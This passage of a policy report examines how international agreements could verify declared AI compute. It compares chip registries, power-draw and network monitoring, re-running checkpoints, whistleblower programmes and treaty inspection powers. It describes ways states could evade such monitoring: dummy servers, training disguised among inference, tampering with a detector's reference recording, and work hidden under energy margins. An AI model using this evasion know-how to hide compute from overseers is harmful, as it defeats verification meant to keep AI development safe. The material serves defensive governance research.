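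The confessions by Romania, South Korea and Libya give a better idea of what inspectors miss, because inspectors had not discovered what these states confessed to. Romania reported in 1992 that its previous government had carried out secret reprocessing experiments in 1985. South Korea reported in 2004 that its scientists had enriched milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. Libya's effort was much larger than either. But states that chose to confess are not a random sample, and Romania and South Korea had done only laboratory work.

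Baker gives two reasons to think that few large secrets remain. A government that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know about it, and a new government may reveal what the old one hid. The first reason applies only to successful programmes, and Israel and South Africa did not quickly announce theirs. A state that abandoned a small project has little reason to mention it, and its government may never be replaced by one that would reveal it.

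The Additional Protocol's good record is similarly hard to interpret. None of the eight states in Heinonen's review had the Protocol in force at the time of their breaches. The Protocol may have deterred cheating, or states that planned to cheat may have avoided adopting it. Some states may also have cheated under it undetected. The known cases are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The delays in the table probably underestimate how long detection takes, for the same reason. The table includes Iran's weapons work, which took about 15 years to come to light, but it cannot include any programme from the same period that is still secret.

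## What a declaration of AI compute would state and which of its figures check one another

No treaty requires states to declare their AI compute, so what we know about such declarations comes from proposals and a few small trials. AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the calculations those chips perform. Training is the long calculation that produces a model from a large body of text or other data. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

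*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven would create a registry of chip locations, six would track chip production, and five would have owners report how they use their chips. The notes to one draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compare its approach to IAEA safeguards. Under the draft, a country could keep using its AI chips as long as inspectors could verify that their use was safe.

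### Why the proposals count chips

An AI developer needs chips, electricity, data and algorithms. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that inspectors could account for chips less intrusively than for the other three, because electricity has many other uses and data and algorithms take up very little space. Chips also come from very few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips.

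Chips therefore have roughly the role that uranium and plutonium have in nuclear safeguards, but the declaration has to cover what the chips did as well as how many there are. A chip can run a model that answers customers' questions in the morning and help train a forbidden model in the afternoon, and it looks the same afterwards.

The proposals differ on how much computing hardware someone can own or use before having to declare it. Baker and colleagues would cover owners and users of thousands of chips. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, would exempt only groups of chips with less computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, or with less than a set amount of memory. A higher limit is easier to enforce but also easier to evade. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024)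 warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together.

### The contents of a declaration

A declaration based on these proposals would have four parts. It would measure work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

| Part | What the state would declare | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The type, serial number and location of each chip | Manufacturers' records and a count on site |
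| Changes | Purchases, sales, transfers, breakdowns and scrapping | Sellers' invoices, shipping papers and the broken chips |
| Electricity | Power used by the servers and by the whole building, hour by hour | The electricity company's meter and the number of chips |
| Work | The FLOP, dates and chips used for each training run, the size of the model and its training data, and all other work | The hours the chips were running, and repeats of a sample of the work |

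Baker and colleagues would also require the models themselves, the training data and the code. These are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would have to check them without being able to copy them.

### Chips against sales and electricity

Inspectors could draw up a material balance for chips, and because chips are countable, it should leave nothing unaccounted for.

A worldwide balance of chips would start with a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million more, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Inspectors with access to the manufacturers' sales records should be able to trace more of the chips. Chips sold before an agreement would still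 be harder to account for than new ones, which inspectors could follow from the factory.

Sales records are useful because someone other than the declaring state keeps them. Iraq was able to hide uranium it bought from Niger and Brazil partly because the sellers did not have to report the sales either. American chip exporters already have to file details of each shipment with their government, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). But Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of shipping papers as weak, because people can forge the papers and many small firms resell chips.

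Counting chips on site is more reliable, but a count can also be wrong. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to smuggle servers to China and replace them with dummies bearing manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Inspectors would therefore need to test that the machines work, in addition to reading their labels.

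A state could also misuse declared losses. If an owner of 10,000 chips could write off 5 per cent a year as broken without showing anyone the remains, it could send 500 chips a year to a secret site. Inspectors could prevent this by insisting on seeing the broken chips, which they could not do with the weapons Iraq destroyed in secret.

Electricity use gives a separate estimate of how many chips are running. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that an H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt in practice. Cooling adds 30 to 110 per cent, and Parshall assumes 60 per cent. So 10,000 chips would use about 10 megawatts at the servers, and the building's main meter would show about 16 megawatts. But because cooling varies, that reading could come from about 7,600 to 12,300 chips. A separate meter on the servers would remove the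 uncertainty about cooling.

Meters at different levels can also expose a hidden load, because the readings at one level must add up to the reading at the level above. Parshall found that two meters on either side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology agreed to within about 0.02 per cent of the load.

### A worked example

Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers. It also declares that it used them for 90 days to train one model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on 15 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words the model learns from).

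At full speed, the chips could have done:

10,000 × 10^15 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Chips never reach this peak in real work, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of the peak that goes into useful work is called utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could have done about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

A standard rule gives the amount of work that the declared run needed:

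6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and then needs about four more operations to work out how to adjust that parameter. (Some models use only part of themselves for each token, and for those the state would have to declare how many parameters were active.)

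The declared run would have taken about 18 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the chips were idle for the other 72 days, the figures agree. But if power records show that the chips were busy throughout, about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP is unexplained, enough for nearly four more runs of the same size.

The unexplained work could have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or inference. Inference needs only about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the same model could have processed about 177 trillion tokens with that much compute. Inspectors could check the inference explanation against the data centre's network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each token a chatbot sends to a customer can carry about 200 bytes of packaging. If the chips had sent all 177 trillion tokens to customers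 at that rate, about 35 petabytes would have left the building. A state could reply that its own researchers used the model inside the building, which would be harder to check.

### How much could hide in the utilisation figure

The result depends on a utilisation figure that inspectors would have to estimate.

| Utilisation | Work done in 90 days (FLOP) | Unexplained after the declared run (FLOP) | Equivalent number of declared runs |
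|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5.2 |

There are large gaps in every row, and this state would have to explain them. A more careful cheat would declare more work. Suppose its chips really ran at 50 per cent utilisation, but it declared 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP of genuine work and said they had run at 30 per cent. The declared work would seem to explain why the power records showed busy chips, but the state would have hidden about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or two and a half runs.

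These unexplained FLOP are the counterpart of material unaccounted for, but the error is much larger. An uncertainty of ten percentage points either side of 40 per cent utilisation is an error of 25 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the plutonium balance of a reprocessing plant. In the example, that error is 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the entire declared run, and the amount grows with the number of chips. Inspectors also cannot measure past calculations again, because a chip does not retain them.

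Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and the equipment, although training commonly reaches about 50 per cent. One of their solutions is to assume that the owner worked efficiently:

Chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the 10,000 chips ran for 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors assume 50 per cent utilisation, the careful cheat's 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP accounts for only 13 million of them. The gap exposes the cheat, but an honest owner who achieved only 30 per cent utilisation would have the same gap. As with Iraq's missing records, a gap is weak evidence of cheating if honest states often have one too. Baker and colleagues suggest helping owners reach the assumed utilisation, possibly with compensation.

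### What power records can add

The energy used per operation varies too much for inspectors to work out the FLOP from the chips' electricity use, though that would be simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this energy on Nvidia's A100 chip. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the numbers involved, while an 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 trillionths. An operator could therefore do the declared work with less energy and use what it saved for hidden 8-bit work, which the A100 can do twice as fast as 16-bit work.

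In the worst case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, the declared work would take up 42 per cent of the machine's capacity. Hidden work running at double speed would fill the other 58 per cent, and would alone perform 1.16 times as many operations as the whole machine could in the declared format. This limit is pessimistic because it assumes that everything favours the cheat at once and that the hidden work consists of multiplying zeros, which would not train a model. But they also constructed a schedule that used the same energy as honest work while hiding work that took up at least 41 per cent of capacity.

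If that percentage held for the 10,000 chips in the example, the state could hide 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for five runs of the declared size. Extra restrictions, such as letting inspectors repeat the declared work under observed conditions, could lower the share it could hide to 5.9 per cent, which is still about three-quarters of a run.

Power records may be more useful for showing what kind of work the chips did. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current in five-second samples while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tried to disguise training by mixing brief updates to a small part of the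 model with inference. The software detected 48 to 88 per cent of this disguised training, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent after they added a rule.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test of a method that is closer to checking a declaration. Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 doing only the declared work, then had software flag anything that looked different. The software detected all 188 periods of training hidden among the declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an operator could defeat the method by secretly training a model while inspectors made their reference recording. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made one hidden training run undetectable, and the software raised no false alarms that might have revealed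 the tampering.

Both trials used a single chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data for a whole data centre. Their method identifies training by its rhythm, because the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training. The best disguise hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. Small-scale tests suggested that training with this disguise would need roughly two to four times as much compute.

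### Re-running a sample of the work

A state could also try to close the gap in its accounts by declaring training runs that never took place. Baker and colleagues would test for this by repeating part of the declared work. During training, developers save copies of the model, known as checkpoints. Inspectors would choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, start from the earlier one, repeat the declared calculation on the declared data, and check whether the result matched the later one.

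The number of checks they need depends on how much of the record is false:

Chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Here f is the share of records that are false and k is the number that inspectors check. If a fifth of the records are false, 20 checks have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much work the state declares. If the run in the example had 1,000 pairs of checkpoints, repeating the computation between 20 of those pairs would take 1,000 similar chips less than four days.

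Random checks could easily miss some kinds of fraud. A state might join parts of different training runs and present them as one, so that only the few joins are false. It might also declare the same work twice, or add pointless calculations to its code to make a run look larger. Baker and colleagues suggest checking every segment with tests that take little compute, searching for duplicates and inspecting the code. Honestly declared work can also fail to repeat exactly, because different chips produce slightly different results, so inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept.

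Re-running declared work shows only that it was declared correctly. Inspectors cannot re-run work that nobody declared, so they would still need compute accounting to judge whether the declaration is complete.

### A data centre that both sides trust

To repeat the work, inspectors need the model, data and code that the developer wants to protect. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose solving this with special network equipment and a neutral data centre.

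The network equipment would calculate a hash, a short string of characters, from all the data travelling over the cables it monitored. Anyone with the original data can calculate the same hash again, but nobody can practically recover the data from the hash or find different data that produces it. The inspectors would keep the hashes and leave the data with its owner.

The states involved would build, inspect and guard the neutral data centre together. When inspectors chose a record to check, the owner would send the original data there. Computers would confirm that the data matched the hash the inspectors already had, so the owner could not substitute harmless data. The computers would then test whether the work followed the rules, and only the result would leave the centre. Harack and colleagues also describe a version that uses security features already built into some leading AI chips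 instead of the network equipment.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device of this kind. Glass fibres would split the light signal so that the owner could see everything the inspectors received, and neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. Because the device would watch only the cables leading in and out of the data centre, it could stop the owner from sending out the results of hidden calculations but could not directly prevent the calculations themselves. Someone would also have to guard the building to stop anyone from carrying the results out or connecting another cable.

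### What inspectors could do now

Inspectors could already check much of the first three parts of a declaration. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. MIRI's *Summary* of that report, updated in 2026, still describes these inspections as possible almost immediately. Avellar and Grunewald think export authorities could start checking shipping papers and inventories within about a year. Ordinary electricity meters can show how many hours the chips ran.

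The declared work is much harder to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre calculations are not verifiable today, but would be after five years of serious effort. They think the network equipment and other devices outside the chips might take only several months to build and install. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, calling a computing facility that all sides trust "a tall order" and expecting most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research.

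Until then, inspectors would need much more access than the IAEA normally has. The notes on If Anyone Builds It warn that chip owners could probably exploit security flaws in current technology to evade remote monitoring. Inspectors would therefore have to stay at the data centres continuously, or the chips would have to be switched off.

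## What could take the place of isotopes, archives and special inspections for AI compute

Inspectors found processed uranium at Varamin 16 years after Iran demolished the plant. They could not expect to find similar traces of past calculations at a data centre. When an AI chip finishes one calculation, the next overwrites its memory, and the electricity it used has turned into heat. The operator can delete the logs and copy the finished model onto a storage drive.

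Evidence of past work will therefore exist only if someone records it while the chips are running and keeps the record where the operator cannot change it. Of the five conditions that helped expose false nuclear declarations, a trace outside the state's control is the hardest to reproduce for compute.

### Traces made in advance

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to record the chips' work. Meters could log power use, devices on the network cables could copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and the chips could sign a certificate for each piece of work. Developers could also give inspectors a hash of each checkpoint on the day they saved it, which would stop them from substituting another later.

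A dated hash does some of what americium did in North Korea, because it proves that a checkpoint existed by a certain day. But inspectors get a hash only if the owner hands it over or a device collects it, whereas americium builds up in plutonium whether or not the owner wants it to. Inspectors would therefore have no hashes from an undeclared data centre.

Storing the checkpoints would cost little. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints need 140 terabytes. At the price Baker and colleagues use, $90 for two terabytes, the drives would cost about $6,300. Checkpoints that allow training to resume are several times larger, but storing them would still cost very little compared with the $300 million price of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each.

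Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost. A log of users' questions to a model may contain medical details or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners could keep the originals themselves, or keep only a random sample that inspectors choose from the hashes without seeing the data. They also suggest deleting the data after perhaps a few days if nothing looks wrong. That would protect privacy, but in the nuclear cases contradictions often emerged years later. If a whistleblower came forward after a year, inspectors would have only the hashes and could do little with them. It would make sense to keep training records much longer than customers' questions.

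Interruptions in monitoring would also do more damage than in nuclear safeguards, because inspectors who lost two weeks of meter readings could not measure anything later to replace them. They would need duplicate meters, and probably a rule that the chips stop when both fail.

Surprise also helped inspectors in North Korea. It would be harder to achieve with compute, because governments will want to examine any device that outsiders attach to their chips, and independent experts need to know how the device works to find its flaws. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential, so that a cheat could not be sure of having beaten every check.

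### Chips sold before the agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by four researchers at MIRI. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people and could destroy humanity. Each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, listing locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction.

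These rules would work best for chips that inspectors could follow from the factory. For older chips, inspectors would have to reconstruct the history, as the IAEA did with South Africa's enrichment plant. But South Africa's operators had kept the daily records themselves, while the records of a chip's history may be spread among a manufacturer, a server company and several resellers.

Recent evidence suggests that the manufacturer's records would not be enough. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. NPR reported that he had never before acknowledged the smuggling of the company's advanced chips to China (*What we learned from Nvidia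 CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He blamed a supply chain with many tiers (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). Gioino summarised his defence as a claim that Nvidia did not know (2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

If Nvidia did not know about the smuggling, a register based on its sales would place the smuggled chips with their first buyers, in the wrong country. If it did know, inspectors could not treat it as a neutral record-keeper. In either case, inspectors would have to trace the chips through the resellers and check serial numbers on site.

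According to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter. Scott also cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A register could give the correct address for every chip and still miss this remote use, so a declaration would also have to name the users.

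Nobody has a good figure for how many chips have been smuggled into China. McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that senators pressed Huang on the numbers. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. With a range that wide, inspectors could not tell whether a Chinese register was nearly complete or was missing several very large data centres.

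Scher and colleagues would compare the registers with several years of sales records, watch smuggling networks and repair shops, and have governments buy up chips, including broken ones. Missing chips would also matter less over time if inspectors tracked all new ones, because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas half of any plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years. But Scher and colleagues object that the missing chips could still be used to train a dangerous model in the meantime, however small their share of the world's chips.

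### Six layers of verification

Inspectors would have to check that the declared work was genuine and followed the rules, that declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that there were no undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all three checks if states built it fully.

| Layer | What inspectors would learn from it | Use against undeclared sites | Main weakness |
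|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What the chips ran, from signed certificates | Chips could refuse unapproved work wherever they were | Flaws in current chips |
| Taps on network cables | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Only if inspectors also track chips from the factory or lock the servers | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | Only with the same tracking or locks | Wide margins of error |
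| Whistleblowers | Whatever employees choose to report | Direct | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Direct | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, intercepts and hacking bring in | Direct | Other countries cannot easily check it |

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 40 per cent chance of finding an undeclared site, it would build the undeclared site, and the chance of catching it would be 40 per cent. The six layers are less independent than they seem when the task is to find undeclared sites. Sensors and taps work only in buildings where someone has installed them. Inspectors cannot track a chip from the factory if it was sold years ago, so for old chips they would depend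 mainly on what people tell them.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to rely on locks built into them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing locks that could resist a capable government would take two to five years. More time would then be needed to get them into chips.

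Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. The chance that at least one of n people reports a violation, if each does so independently with probability p, is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 287 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 94 per cent. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may take over much of the engineering and so reduce the number of people who know. With 30 people, the chance would be only 26 per cent. A government could also select loyal staff. If that lowered each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 287 reports would fall to 25 per cent.

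The formula is also too optimistic because people who fear the same police do not decide independently whether to talk. Iraq's secret nuclear project was large, yet nobody gave the IAEA hard information about it before the Gulf War. To make reporting safer, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectorate run a secure building near each company. Employees would visit regularly, for the same length of time each visit, so that their employer could not tell who had spoken. This would protect anyone willing to talk, but a government might still leave the people who knew most off the list of employees.

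### Finding an undeclared data centre in time

Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a little less than developers used to train leading models in 2025. They calculate how quickly groups of chips could reach this limit and rate the methods that other countries could use to find those chips.

| H100s working together | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering groups of this size | Satellite images | Power monitoring |
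|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Not listed as useful |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Not listed as useful | Not listed as useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not listed as useful | Not listed as useful |

Like the IAEA's timeliness goals, the targets roughly follow the time each group would need to break the rules. (They do not quite fit the treaty text, which gives 120 days for every group above the limit.)

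Large sites are hard to hide because they need substations, power lines and cooling, and give off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors could visit other big electricity users, such as aluminium smelters, to check that they are not data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. Below that size, satellite images help less and less. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because both would miss well-hidden sites and chips spread over many places. Sales records and whistleblowers could still reveal smaller groups of chips.

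A training run also leaves inspectors much less time than a nuclear programme. Iran kept inspectors from taking swipe samples at Kalaye Electric for six months in 2003, and they still found uranium. Developers usually train leading models in a few months, so a similar delay could outlast the run. The operators could then copy the model, and inspectors who seized the chips would not know how many copies existed.

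### Powers of inspection

The draft treaty borrows from the IAEA but differs from it in important ways.

| | IAEA | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask for a disputed inspection | The agency | Any member country |
| Who decides | The state must agree, unless the Board calls action essential and urgent | The Executive Council by consensus, at first only the United States and China |
| Time to give access | No fixed limit for a special inspection; 24 hours or less at many places under the Additional Protocol | 24 hours |
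| Number allowed | No annual limit | 20 a year in each country, unless the Council changes the limit |
| Protection for informants | None in the NPT | A ban on retaliation, and asylum |
| Who finds a violation | The Board, by majority vote | The Executive Council |

The draft calls these "challenge inspections". Once the Council approved one, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it until the team got in, whereas inspectors in Iraq in 1991 had to chase the trucks themselves.

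But because the Council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. North Korea had no such veto on the IAEA's Board. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The power to demand an inspection is therefore weakest in the two countries that matter most. To compensate, the draft would keep inspectors at declared data centres and have the United States and China separately investigate each other. That could work while both have good spies, but other members would have to trust the two countries.

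### Secrets, tips and the inspectorate's files

An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium without learning how a state's centrifuges work, but a compute inspector has to test the secret models, data and code. Under the draft, inspectors checking a training run could not take away data or storage devices. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the team for a challenge inspection, and the team would report only what was relevant to the treaty. Baker and colleagues propose tests that at first give only a yes-or-no result and release more information if doubt remains.

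The draft also allows less foreign access at sites sensitive for national security. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might think this unfair. This exception could also leave the weakest checks at military data centres, where a government could most easily justify secrecy. In 1993 the IAEA offered to inspect North Korean sites in a way that protected military secrets, which seems a better rule.

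Challenge inspections would require "credible information", but the draft does not explain how to test a tip. Inspectors could test a tip about a hidden building fairly easily, since they would recognise a data centre once they got inside. A document about what a declared data centre did last spring would be much harder to test, because inspectors could compare it only with logs made at the time. If those logs were missing, they could not expose a forgery as quickly as the IAEA exposed the Niger letters.

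Iran obtained confidential IAEA documents, which shows that an inspectorate's files can reach the country it is inspecting. The draft treaty requires its technical body to protect informants' identities, but also to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. These rules would conflict if a Chinese engineer reported a hidden data centre in China. Even if the technical body removed the engineer's name, the Chinese government might learn before an inspection what the inspectors knew. The treaty would need an exception for evidence against the country that would receive it.

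### Deciding that a gap is a violation

The IAEA evaluates each state as a whole by comparing its declarations with inspection results, open sources and third-party information. The draft creates a division that could do similar work for compute. Baker and colleagues suggest checks it could make, such as whether a company's spending adds up or its stated purposes make sense. They would be suspicious, for instance, if a major AI company claimed to have used $1 billion of compute for weather simulations. A compute inspectorate could also copy the IAEA's distinction between concluding that declared activities are peaceful and concluding that there are no undeclared ones.

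When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspect site or employees more closely, then request more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the owner switch off the chips during the investigation, which would be expensive but would stop any forbidden run at declared sites. Nuclear inspectors have never had an equally quick way to stop a suspected violation.

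Under the draft, a country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the Council then approved an inspection at once, the inspectors could arrive on the sixth day. By then 10,000 H100s could have passed the training limit five times. The procedure is fast enough to interrupt a run lasting months, but to stop a run just above the limit, inspectors would need the power to pause the chips.

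An agreement could also make failure to keep the required logs a violation. Inspectors would then not need to prove what the chips had done, just as the IAEA's Board did not need to decide how much plutonium North Korea had hidden. But if honest operators often lost their logs, a lost log would prove as little as Iraq's missing records did. It might justify a fine, a pause or closer inspection, but not an attack.

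This matters because the draft lets individual countries take "Protective Actions", including military strikes as a last resort, on "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence. The Council reviews the action but does not have to approve it beforehand. In 2003 the United States and Britain thought their evidence against Iraq was credible. Scher and colleagues argue that countries will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that stating the rules openly should limit abuse. Even so, a government could go to war because it misread the evidence before inspectors had tested it.

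### Optimists and doubters

AI chips are easier to track than uranium in some respects. They cannot be mined, few companies can make them, and developers of leading models need thousands. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could monitor most of the world's AI chips, and that their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. They expect that states could eventually have several independent checks, all of which a cheat would have to defeat.

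Many of the doubts come from the same authors. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. They found little research on the specific problems as of early 2025, and they count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of monitoring devices, about the price of 140 H100s. Huang raises a practical doubt in his testimony, where he described smuggling that export controls already forbid.

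Doubters can also argue that any limit on compute will become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100 H100s four months would take them about four days three years later, and satellites would not find so small a site. The draft would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. Enforcing that ban would mean monitoring what researchers work on, and someone can test a new idea on far fewer chips than it takes to train a leading model.

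The optimists have a good case about very large data centres, which governments can find with existing methods. The doubters have the stronger case about groups of a few hundred chips, at least until inspectors can account for the chips sold before an agreement.
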